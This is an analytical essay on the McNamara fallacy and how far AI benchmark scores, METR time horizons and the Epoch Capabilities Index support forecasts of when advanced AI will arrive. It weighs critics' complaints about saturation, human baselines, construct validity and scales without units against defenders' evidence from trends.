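# Benchmark scores as evidence of AI progress, and the McNamara critique of forecasts built on them

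## The McNamara fallacy and how benchmark scores become forecasts

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. The tasks might be exam questions to answer, photographs to label or software bugs to fix. Because the tasks stay the same while the models change, researchers can track scores over the years, and the scores have usually risen. People who forecast when AI will match or overtake human experts often start from that rise. Critics object that a score covers only what someone found easy to test. They are warning against the McNamara fallacy, which is judging by what is easy to measure and treating the rest as unimportant or unreal.

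### Where the idea comes from

Daniel Yankelovich, an American social scientist who founded a marketing and research firm, coined the term in October 1971 in "The New Odds", a speech about marketing to the Sales Executives Club of New York. Robert McNamara had been president of the Ford Motor Company before he served as US Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, and he ran both institutions by numbers. Yankelovich had done research for Ford in McNamara's time. *The McNamara Fallacy*, an illustrated newsletter essay by Jono, retells how the company, when it assessed the research, threw out the findings on what small cars meant to people and kept the demographic statistics, though the statistics mattered less.

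Yankelovich described a progression of four steps, which Today in Science History's *Daniel Yankelovich Quotes* reproduces from a November 1971 magazine article. The first is to measure whatever is easy to measure, which he didn't object to. The second is to disregard what is hard to measure or give it an arbitrary number, which he called "artificial and misleading". The third is to presume that what is hard to measure isn't very important, which he called "blindness", and the fourth is to claim that it doesn't exist, which he called "suicide". Counting things is therefore not enough to commit the fallacy. McNamara made much the same point in his own defence in a commencement speech, relayed in Law Department Management Blog's *Robert McNamara quote that pertains to benchmarks, their limitations and contributions*. He granted that some things can't be measured precisely, but said this excuses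 nobody from analysing the things that can.

The standard example is the Vietnam War. The United States wanted to keep the South Vietnamese government in place and had no plan to conquer the North, so it couldn't measure progress by territory gained. The army counted enemy dead instead, on the theory that the other side would eventually run out of replacements. By these numbers the United States was winning, but they left out morale, political support and the will to go on fighting. In 1962 Brigadier General Edward Lansdale reportedly told McNamara that his list of indicators lacked an "x-factor", the feelings of ordinary rural Vietnamese. McNamara pencilled it in, asked what it was, then erased it and told Lansdale that he couldn't measure it.

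Many of the body counts were also false. In a 1977 survey of 173 generals who had served in Vietnam, 61% thought the counts "grossly exaggerated". One operation, Speedy Express, reported more than 10,000 enemy dead but only 748 captured weapons. Officers inflated the counts because they were under pressure to report bodies. This problem is separate from the McNamara fallacy. It is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure stops measuring well once it becomes a target. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) applies the same law to the public leaderboards on which AI developers compete. Ordinary measurement error is a third problem, in which a reading is only noisy or biased and more careful counting would fix it.

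The McNamara fallacy can occur with accurate data. If every figure from Vietnam had been correct, the total would still have been little evidence of whether the North would give up. With AI benchmarks, mistakes in the answer key cause measurement error, and Goodhart's law applies when a developer trains a model toward the test. A reader commits the McNamara fallacy by treating an honest and accurate score as a measure of everything that matters.

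### A substitute measure that works, sometimes

An objection that ruled out every substitute measure would be a poor one, and medicine shows where to draw the line. Cancer patients want to live longer or to live better. Finding out whether a drug lengthens life takes time and many patients, so trials often report progression-free survival, the time until a tumour grows past a set threshold or the patient dies. Patients do not feel a tumour cross that threshold. Christopher Booth and Elizabeth Eisenhauer asked in the title of a 2012 article whether this endpoint was "meaningful or simply measurable". Booth's paper found that 26% of randomized drug trials for three common cancers over a period starting in 2005 used it as the primary endpoint, according to HemOnc Today's *Quest for clinically meaningful PFS benefit an ‘imperfect science’* (2014).

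In 2008, for example, US regulators gave the drug bevacizumab accelerated approval for metastatic breast cancer because it delayed progression. They withdrew the approval in 2011, after further trials found a smaller delay than expected and no gain in survival. *Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials*, which recounts the case, concludes that researchers must validate this surrogate separately for each type of cancer, indication and treatment.

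Researchers validate a substitute by collecting trials that recorded both outcomes and measuring how well a drug's effect on the substitute predicts its effect on survival or quality of life. Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care treats a substitute as highly reliable if the lower bound of the correlation's 95% confidence interval is at least 0.85, and as invalid if the upper bound is 0.70 or less. Few substitutes predict these outcomes well. *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment*, which gives these thresholds, also cites a review of cancer drugs approved on substitute endpoints, in which only 14% were later shown to improve survival. *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* still defends using substitutes where validation studies support them, but argues that current use goes far beyond that.

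That seems the right standard for AI benchmarks too. A score is a legitimate substitute for usefulness if models that improve on the benchmark also improve, by a predictable amount, at the work people care about. Checking this requires data on both, and showing that it holds for programming would not show that it holds for nursing or law.

### From a score to a date

*Saturation* occurs when top models score so close to a benchmark's ceiling that it no longer tells them apart. A *human baseline* is the score of a particular group of people on a benchmark. Developers use it to claim "human-level" performance, and what that claim means depends on who was in the group, such as specialists or paid volunteers with no training. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. The term comes from psychology, where, as Transformer's *When high scores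 don't mean high intelligence* explains, researchers wanted to assess traits that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence and extroversion.

A forecast that begins with benchmark scores then needs four inferences:

1. The score shows that the model has some ability.
2. The ability lets the model do useful work.
3. Scores from successive models show a rate of progress.
4. That rate, carried forward, gives a date.

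Most academic criticism of benchmarks concerns the inference from **score to ability**, which is a question of construct validity. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022) compared the field's favourite tests to a museum in a Sesame Street book that claims to hold everything in the world but has only a few oddly chosen rooms. ImageNet tests the labelling of a finite collection of photographs, but its users came to treat it as a measure of general visual understanding. In *Measuring what matters*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and judged very few of them rigorous. Alampara, Schilling-Wilhelmi and Jablonka (2025) built a chemistry benchmark partly from university exam questions, and they concede in *Lessons from the trenches on evaluating machine learning systems in materials science* that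 it is hard to say which skills it measures. The ranking of models on it also changed with the scoring rule. Critics also challenge this inference by pointing to saturation, test questions that leak into training data and generous human baselines.

Defenders of benchmarks argue that a flawed test can still rank models correctly. Koyejo, in *Compass and certificate*, cites a 2019 experiment in which Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models kept almost exactly the same order. In Koyejo's reading, defenders want a compass, which shows a builder whether the new model beats the old one, while critics attack a certificate, which would show an outsider that a model is fit for some use. Both can be right. But a forecaster also needs to know how much better each model is than the last and how far models are from the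 capability being forecast, and a ranking shows neither.

The McNamara fallacy in the strict sense is most likely to enter when forecasters infer useful work from ability, because a job includes much that no test covers. Much of the argument concerns the *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate. In March 2025 the AI evaluator METR put the best model's time horizon at roughly an hour, at 50% success, and found that the figure doubled every seven months. Ho (2025) argued in *Where’s my ten minute AGI?* that if AI could really do most hour-long tasks, it should already have taken over far more work than it had. According to *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post*, an AI that could do anything a remote worker does in a month would be ready to automate much of the economy, but only if results on software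 and reasoning tasks generalise to everything else. Trials of developer productivity and records from inside AI companies provide more direct evidence about the inference from ability to useful work than any benchmark can.

Turning scores into a rate of progress requires an *interval scale*, one on which a unit means the same amount everywhere, as with degrees Celsius. Percentages of questions answered aren't guaranteed to have this property, as *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* points out. Changing the units doesn't solve the problem. According to *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, METR's time horizon is roughly an exponential function of a model's total score on METR's tasks, so equal gains in score multiply the horizon by roughly the same factor. If ten points double the horizon, scores of 40, 50, 60 and 70 could correspond to horizons of one, two, four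 and eight hours. Progress is then steady when measured in points, but when measured in hours the last step is four times as large as the first. The models and data are the same either way, so they can't show whether "capability" grew steadily or accelerated.

Too little data can undermine a forecast as much as a doubtful scale can. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading models of 2025 had time horizons between one and four hours, and that METR's suite had just 14 tasks of that length. The main replies to such objections are the time horizon itself, whose unit, time, at least has meaning outside the test, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that the research group Epoch AI fits to scores on many benchmarks.

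**Rate to date.** The last inference is arithmetic, but it assumes that the trend continues and that some level on the scale marks the event in question. METR's figures from March 2025 were a horizon of about one hour and a doubling time of seven months. If the event is a horizon of one working month, about 167 hours, reaching it takes log₂ 167, or about 7.4, doublings. At seven months each, that is 52 months, which gives a date in mid-2029. This roughly matches the "within five years" that, according to *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post*, many readers took from METR's paper. A doubling time of four months would bring the date forward to August 2027, while a threshold ten times as high, with the original doubling time, would delay it by almost two years. Small disagreements about the earlier inferences therefore lead to large differences in the forecast date.

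Real forecasts are seldom this simple. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* calls the time horizon the main input to the timelines in AI 2027, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress. Some of the scenario's authors dispute this, according to a correction in *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*. Criticism of METR's time-horizon trend weakens AI 2027 only to the extent that the scenario's dates depend on that trend.

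### The label, and which way the error runs

Most critics of AI benchmarks do not mention McNamara. Raji and colleagues write about construct validity, and *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, relies on Goodhart's law. Alampara and colleagues do name the fallacy, listing its four steps and saying that many benchmarks suffer from it. Their examples include the heavy use of multiple-choice questions, which are easy to mark, and materials-discovery models that score well for predicting properties of substances nobody can make. They call the result "phantom progress", a gain on the leaderboard with no gain in practice. Dietmar Jannach and Christine Bauer use the name in the title of a 2020 article on recommender systems, and *AI Fairness in Practice* (2024) applies it to developers who think statistics alone can solve social problems. These works concern how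 people build and judge AI systems. Applying the fallacy to forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive is a natural further step.

A forecast that commits the McNamara fallacy can err in either direction, because whatever a score leaves out may be better or worse than the score suggests. Reiter (2025), in *Benchmarks distract us from what matters*, gives an example where it was better. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had improved at handling emotion, but people dismissed the improvement because it was hard to measure. Reiter, who had been trying without success to get support for benchmarks in this area, thought this reasoning was circular, because an ability that few people want to test comes to seem unimportant, and then even fewer people want to test it. Anyone tracking GPT-4.5 by its scores alone would have underrated its ability to handle emotion.

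Forecasts can underestimate progress even where good tests exist. On January 14, 2026, a METR staff member published predictions for that year. A month later, in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, the same person reported that the ones about software engineering already felt "much too conservative". *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* argued that straight lines on graphs do not justify expecting human-level AI before 2030, but a note added in 2026 reads "It looks like I was wrong!"

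## The case that benchmark scores mislead about progress

Some forecasts for 2026 turned out too cautious, but a forecast can be too cautious and still rest on weak evidence. Critics' four main complaints about benchmark scores as evidence are that the best models soon bunch together at the top of a test, that "human-level" depends on which people took the test and under what conditions, that many tests don't measure what their names suggest, and that scores have no fixed unit. Someone can accept all four complaints and still want benchmarks. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), the computer scientist Moritz Hardt considers benchmarks fundamentally broken, but thinks that the field can repair them and that they have driven progress.

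### Tests that stop telling models apart

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text-based benchmarks and 14 properties that might affect how long a test stays useful, such as its age, its size and who wrote the questions. They count a benchmark as saturated only when the top models' scores are both close to the ceiling and indistinguishable within the margin of error. If the scores are indistinguishable but not close to the ceiling, the benchmark has "stagnated", and a better kind of model may still pull ahead on it. They leave human performance out of the definition because models can match people on a test and still differ measurably from one another.

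The saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores on a benchmark divided by the statistical error in that gap. The index is 1 when the gap is zero and falls toward 0 as the gap outgrows the error. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 scored at least 0.7, which counts as high or very high saturation.

The "nearly half" figure depends on how the index is calculated. Suppose the top five models score between 87% and 90% on a test of 1,000 questions. To stop a few very large benchmarks from distorting the results, Akhtar and colleagues compute the error as if a test had only the square root of its actual number of questions, here about 32. The error in the 3-point gap is then about 8 percentage points and the index is 0.87, which counts as highly saturated. With all 1,000 questions in the formula, the error is 1.4 points and the index drops to 0.01, which counts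 as low. When Akhtar and colleagues made this change for their whole sample, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18% of them stayed in the same saturation band. The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so five models stuck at 40% can look as saturated as five models at 95%. Some of the 29 may therefore be benchmarks on which models have stalled well below a perfect score.

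Benchmarks curated by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, although differences in age still complicate the comparison. Hiding the test questions from the public made no detectable difference, even though developers do this to stop models from memorising the answers. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a benefit. Switching from multiple choice to open-ended answers didn't reduce saturation either. Larger tests were less saturated, but this partly follows from the formula, because more questions mean a smaller error. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were already saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, and this trend was not statistically significant.

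New tests also saturate quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, records scores rising from roughly 12% to 66.3% on OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks on ordinary desktop software. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work such as compiling code and setting up servers, the best score rose from 20% in February 2025 to 77.3% a year later. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, rose from under 10% to 38.3% in a year. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of a popular knowledge test, just over four points separated the top 15 models in early 2026.

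A forecaster who wants a rate of progress therefore gets only a short run of useful data from each test. Once scores approach the ceiling they have to flatten, whatever is happening to the models, and joining the old test to a new one requires assumptions about how the two relate. (The Epoch Capabilities Index is one attempt to make that join.)

Akhtar and colleagues themselves acknowledge that if a benchmark is valid, a cluster of models near the ceiling may indicate real mastery. That seems right, and it limits what the saturation argument can establish. Saturation makes it hard to tell how fast AI is improving, but it gives no reason to think that AI isn't improving. It also undercuts claims that a flattening curve shows a slowdown.

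### "Human-level", compared with whom

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software problems collected from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Stanford HAI writes that performance on it rose from about 60% in 2024 to "close to 100%" in 2025. The passage accompanies a chart that shows every score as a percentage of the human baseline, not as the share of problems solved. The raw scores appear later in the same chapter. In February 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus, solved about 76.8% of the problems when all the models ran inside the same agent software.

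Both numbers can be right. The first means that models had nearly caught up with the human baseline, and the second that they still failed on almost a quarter of the problems. Quoting the first without the words "of the human baseline" makes it sound as if models solved nearly all the problems, when they solved just over three quarters. The chart also labels the benchmark "autonomous software engineering", although it tests patching known faults, so someone retelling the result carelessly could easily claim that models can do a software engineer's job.

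Critics' numbers can mislead in the same way. The chapter's highlights include a warning of error rates "up to 42%" in widely used benchmarks, the worst being GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The chart behind this figure plots "Precision@50", which usually means the share of the 50 most suspicious items that turn out to be faulty. If it means that here, the 42% does not estimate the share of faulty questions in the whole test.

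Human baselines also vary. On OSWorld, the humans were computer science students, who solved about 72% of the tasks. On LongBench v2, which tests the understanding of very long documents, human experts scored 53.7% and the best model 57.7%. But the experts had only 15 minutes, so the result doesn't show that the model would beat experts with more time.

Even a fair comparison with well-chosen experts measures only the skill on the test. In 2025 Google's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In March 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had the best score of any model on ClockBench, a test of 720 questions about analog clocks, but it answered only 50.6% correctly, while people managed about 90%. The median error on wrong answers was three minutes for people and between one and three hours for the models. An employer can infer a good deal from a person's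 exam result about skills that weren't on the exam, since someone who can solve olympiad problems can be relied on to read a clock, but the same inference is unsafe for AI models.

The clock result is nine months old, and the gap on easy questions has narrowed since. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models in November on 544 prompts that most people would find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when each model had to be right every time across repeated attempts and variants.

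Some of that drop is simple arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with its mistakes scattered at random, will get four answers in a row right about 89% of the time. The lower figure is closer to what a 97% score means for somebody who needs the right answer every time, and it isn't necessarily evidence of a weakness hidden by the higher one. The effect grows with the length of the job. At 97% reliability per step, the chance of completing twenty steps without a mistake is 54%.

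There are two good replies to *Humanity's First Exam*. First, its prompts are a selected sample. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries and a failure would look absurd to an ordinary person. The results therefore can't show how often models fail on easy questions in general, and that rate is presumably lower. Second, all five top models solved every family of questions at least once, so they lacked consistency, not ability, and that may be easier to fix.

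Vision is a more persistent problem. It accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with vision than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), another November test, also found that models struggle with vision. Their accuracy at counting objects ranged from 4.6% to 27.5%, even as their overall scores rose. Before OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was added to the comparison, the same 16% of items had gone unsolved by all eight models in all three runs.

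Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, doubts that unevenness of this kind is a defect in AI. Human ability looks smooth to us because we use it as the standard. Lewis imagines a bat scientist who admires human eyesight but is appalled by our biosonar. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the clock results show that AI is a sham. It doesn't justify the phrase "human-level", though, because most jobs were designed around what humans find easy, and a forecast that AI will take over those jobs has to account for the gaps in what AI can do.

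### What the tests measure

The complaint about construct validity is supported by more data than the others. Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 papers published from 2018 to 2024 at six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and an AI model screened those down to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then read the 522 and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, the reviewers recorded what the benchmark was claimed to measure, the tasks and scoring method it used, and the evidence the paper offered.

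- About 78% of the papers defined the ability they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.
- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.
- Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when they compared models.
- About 53% gave any evidence that the benchmark was valid.

One of their examples shows that a test can mislead even if every question is sound. The AIME, an American mathematics competition that many developers use as a benchmark, doesn't allow calculators, so its setters choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A perfect score would not show how well a model handles the awkward numbers that come up in practice.

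The percentages are approximate, since agreement between two reviewers reading the same paper was moderate, averaging 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also stops in 2024, before many of the tests that forecasters now cite came out. It mostly measures how carefully people built and documented their benchmarks, and a test can be valid even if its paper offers no evidence of validity.

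For *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. If "reasoning" benchmarks measure reasoning, they should rank the models in much the same order as one another, and in a somewhat different order from benchmarks of, say, knowledge. But among capability benchmarks, rankings often agreed about as well between tests with different labels as between tests with the same label. Among safety benchmarks, tests with the same label often disagreed. One widely reported measure of social bias ranked models more like the reasoning tests did than like other tests of bias did.

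Critics can take this result to mean that the labels are unreliable, so a headline about a leap in "reasoning" may be about something else. Defenders can say that if capability tests with different names all rank the models similarly, they must be measuring something real and general, and a forecaster interested in overall progress can ignore the labels. The defenders' reading seems more important for forecasting, but the study supports it less firmly than the correlations suggest. The openly available models among the 53 ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Across a range that wide, large models may beat small ones at almost anything, and rankings of the leading models alone might agree much less. The similar rankings may also partly reflect skill at taking tests.

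### Scores without a unit

Lewis's main argument is that even if the tests track some general ability, they only rank models. If one pupil scores six out of ten on a maths test and another scores four, the first is probably better at maths, but nobody would call that pupil 50% better. Claims about acceleration compare the size of one improvement with the size of the next, so they need an interval scale.

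A small example shows how much scores depend on the choice of questions. Imagine four models, A to D, released a year apart, and three tests of 100 questions each. On every test, all four models can answer 20 of the questions, and none of them can answer another 20. The other 60 are a mixture of easy, medium and hard questions. Model A can answer none of these, B can answer the easy ones, C the easy and medium ones, and D all of them.

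| Test | Easy / medium / hard | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Yearly gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly hard | 10 / 20 / 30 | 20% | 30% | 50% | 80% | 10, 20, 30 |
| Even mix | 20 / 20 / 20 | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 20, 20, 20 |
| Mostly easy | 30 / 20 / 10 | 20% | 50% | 70% | 80% | 30, 20, 10 |

Progress accelerates on the first test, holds steady on the second and stalls on the third. The models are the same in every row, all three tests rank them correctly, and no score is near zero or 100%. To know which row is accurate, we would need to know whether the step from easy to medium is as big as the step from medium to hard, and we can't learn that by counting correct answers.

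Something similar happens with real tests. On MMLU, the original version of the knowledge test mentioned earlier, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo scored within about one point of each other. On MMLU-Pro the gap was nine points, as Stanford HAI notes. Designers want tests that separate today's models from one another and from next year's, so they favour questions at the edge of what models can do. Kelly and colleagues, for example, threw out starting questions that no model got wrong. The shape of a curve therefore partly reflects when people wrote the test and which models they had in mind.

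Even if each point on a benchmark represented an equal step in difficulty, the scores wouldn't show how much each point matters. Lewis suggests that an autopilot that gets 99% of its control inputs right is useless, and that almost all the value lies in the last fraction of a percent. In science, the first few percent may matter most, since a system that made a breakthrough on a few percent of its attempts would already be transformative. Lewis concludes that the scores can't support either the claim that "AI is improving exponentially" or the claim that "AI is hitting a wall."

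Lewis does allow some judgements of size. People can often tell that one gap is much bigger than another without having a unit for either. For example, the gap in democracy between the United States and North Korea is bigger than the gap between Iceland and the United States. By the same reasoning, the gap between a model that can barely write a working function and one that can port a large program is plainly bigger than the gap between two neighbours on a leaderboard. Finer comparisons, such as whether progress was faster in 2026 than in 2025, are less reliable without a unit, and they tend to be the ones that move forecast dates.

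Forecasters can also avoid the problem by predicting the score itself. In the table, someone who had seen only models A, B and C could have continued the pattern in any row, with a gain of 30, 20 or 10 points, and correctly predicted that model D would score 80%. They didn't need to know which row showed the "true" rate of progress. Lewis doesn't object to extrapolating a measure in its own terms, but a forecast of when anything beyond the score will happen still depends on the level chosen to mark that event.

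## The case that benchmark trends are usable evidence

Forecasters who use benchmarks can accept that a single score is weak evidence, because they rely on trends. They mainly use trends in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines dozens of tests, and in METR's time horizon, which is measured in hours of human work.

### Many tests on one scale

Models are as hard to tell apart near 0% as they are near the ceiling, as Epoch AI points out, so Epoch fits many benchmarks together. Each model gets one number, its capability C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a steepness α, which sets how quickly scores climb once models are good enough to answer some of the questions. Then:

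expected score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Epoch looks for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce the scores it has collected, which covered about 40 benchmarks and 200 models in the original study. The models don't all need scores on the same benchmarks, just as chess ratings can compare players who have never played each other.

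Suppose five models are released a year apart, each exactly one unit more capable than the last, and α is 1.

| Capability C | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier test, D = 0 | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% | 98% |
| Harder test, D = 3 | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% |

The formula gives the same steady progress for both tests, even though the yearly gain shrinks from 23 points to 3 on the easier test and grows from 7 points to 23 on the harder one. Anyone watching only the easier test would conclude that progress had almost stopped.

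It does so only if the S-curve has the right shape. The steps in C are equal because Epoch assumes that curve, so Lewis's objection that AI capability has no interval scale still stands. But the ECI removes the false slowdown that a ceiling causes, and forecasters can check it by seeing whether a model's scores on some tests predict its scores on others.

On Epoch AI's index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch requires at least four benchmark results per model, and it adds its own test runs and independent leaderboards to developers' figures to limit cherry-picking. When the index launched, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. These measures don't protect the index from developers who train models toward popular tests. Epoch sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more than others.

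### Whether progress has sped up

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for acceleration in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a coding test. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. It then checked how well each curve predicted the following months, which is a harder test than fitting a curve to known points.

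Three of the four measures had accelerated. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for older models and another, two to three times as steep, for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Several curves that keep accelerating fit almost as well, so the data can't show whether the pace changed once or is still increasing. The two possibilities lead to very different forecasts over several years.

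WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers haven't trained for such conditions. The three measures that did accelerate consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so developers can train models on huge numbers of graded attempts. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to check.

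General scores would be more useful to a forecaster if they predicted results on tests of paid work. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, checked this on 12 benchmarks from a public leaderboard, including four "economic" benchmarks that imitate professional tasks or multi-step work with software tools. Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11, using 96 model configurations, some of which were the same model at different effort settings. A simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation in the hidden ones. Using three statistical factors instead of the average raised this to 81%, while release date and scale alone explained 46%.

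So a broad average helps predict scores on tests that aren't in it, which supports the defenders. This result is weaker evidence for a single underlying ability, because the first of the three factors alone explained only 11%. The 11 predictors also included the other three economic benchmarks, which made prediction easier. Zhu predicted one set of test scores from another, so the result can't show that either set predicts job performance.

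### Measuring difficulty in human hours

To find the length of a task, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to complete it as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task, which a program usually scores. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

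ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length in human time, a reflects the agent's ability, and b sets how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is the length at which log₂(t) equals a/b. For example, if t is in minutes, an agent with a = 4.2 and b = 0.6 would have a 50% horizon of 2⁷, or 128 minutes. Its 80% horizon would be about 26 minutes, but it would still have about a 24% chance of success on an eight-hour task.

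The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, and an agent usually finishes them several times faster than a person would. The 50% success rate is an average, and an agent's success rate varies from task to task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

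METR has struggled to keep its tasks hard enough for the models. In January 2026 it enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the period to February, already called the new suite "nearly saturated". In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

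METR then built harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months (about 110 days). The doubling time had already been falling. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

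Extending METR's March 2025 trend (one hour, doubling every seven months) by 20 months would have given a forecast of about seven hours for November 2026. The best models reached almost four times that. METR changed the tasks in between, so the comparison isn't exact, but the forecast was clearly too low.

Models did worse where success is a matter of judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score. METR is hard to accuse of the McNamara fallacy here, because it tested abilities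 that its main measure leaves out and published the poor results. A forecaster who quotes the 27-hour figure without mentioning the judgment tasks is more open to that criticism.

### From 27 hours to a working month

A horizon of one working month (167 hours) is only log₂(167/27), or about 2.6, doublings from 27 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, reaching it would take about nine months, until late summer 2027. At the older rate of seven months per doubling, it would take about 18 months, until mid-2028.

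*METR Time Horizons*, a post written after the January update, gave a reason to expect the slower rate. It put growth at about tenfold a year and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) took up a sizeable share of computing budgets and could no longer grow so quickly. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown hadn't arrived by November.

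The calculation estimates when AI will have an even chance of completing month-long software tasks that have clear instructions and automatic scoring. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people who share the chart often imply something much bigger, that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR rejects that reading. Its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, which involves other people and goals that no program can score, and agents do worse on messier tasks. The human times also come from people new to the project, so an eight-hour horizon is closer to a new freelancer's first day than to a day's work by an employee who knows the code.

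METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from very different starting points, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If a field's horizon is a hundred times shorter, it is 6.6 doublings behind, or about two years at the current rate. That would delay the forecast for the field without overturning it, provided that the field's horizon really does grow at the same rate. (Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that horizons on real research work are much shorter and also grow more slowly.)

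### How the AI Futures Project uses trends

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, once called METR's suite "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Its latest forecast depends on it much less. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, tried to date a "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. None of the methods they list is a direct extrapolation of time horizons:

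- Extending the recent growth of AI "research taste" in a straight line gives July or September 2027.
- Extending staff reports of how much AI multiplies their work, on an exponential curve, gives mid-2028.
- Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation gives late 2027.
- Using the ECI, they estimate how much extra help with research each additional point brings, and extend the growth in that figure. The answer is July or December 2027, depending on how much automation they assume had happened a year earlier.

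They also ran the group's full simulation of AI progress and kept only the runs that match METR's recent estimate of how much AI is accelerating work at Anthropic. The median date for the milestone in these runs is February 2027, or somewhat later if the runs are also required to match a slower pace in May 2026. All the project's forecasters now expect the milestone in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development.

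The methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. Several use figures from the same company, and Lifland and colleagues concede that staff may overstate how much AI helps them. METR's report on Anthropic influenced Lifland and colleagues more than any other source. It also relies partly on the ECI, on which Anthropic has progressed about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Refuting METR's time-horizon graph would therefore leave most of this forecast intact, but a serious flaw in the ECI or the Anthropic data would badly weaken it.

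The project's own model had also predicted too little acceleration. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version put the chance of an acceleration as large as the one Lifland and colleagues now infer below 4%.

### Does the time horizon survive scrutiny?

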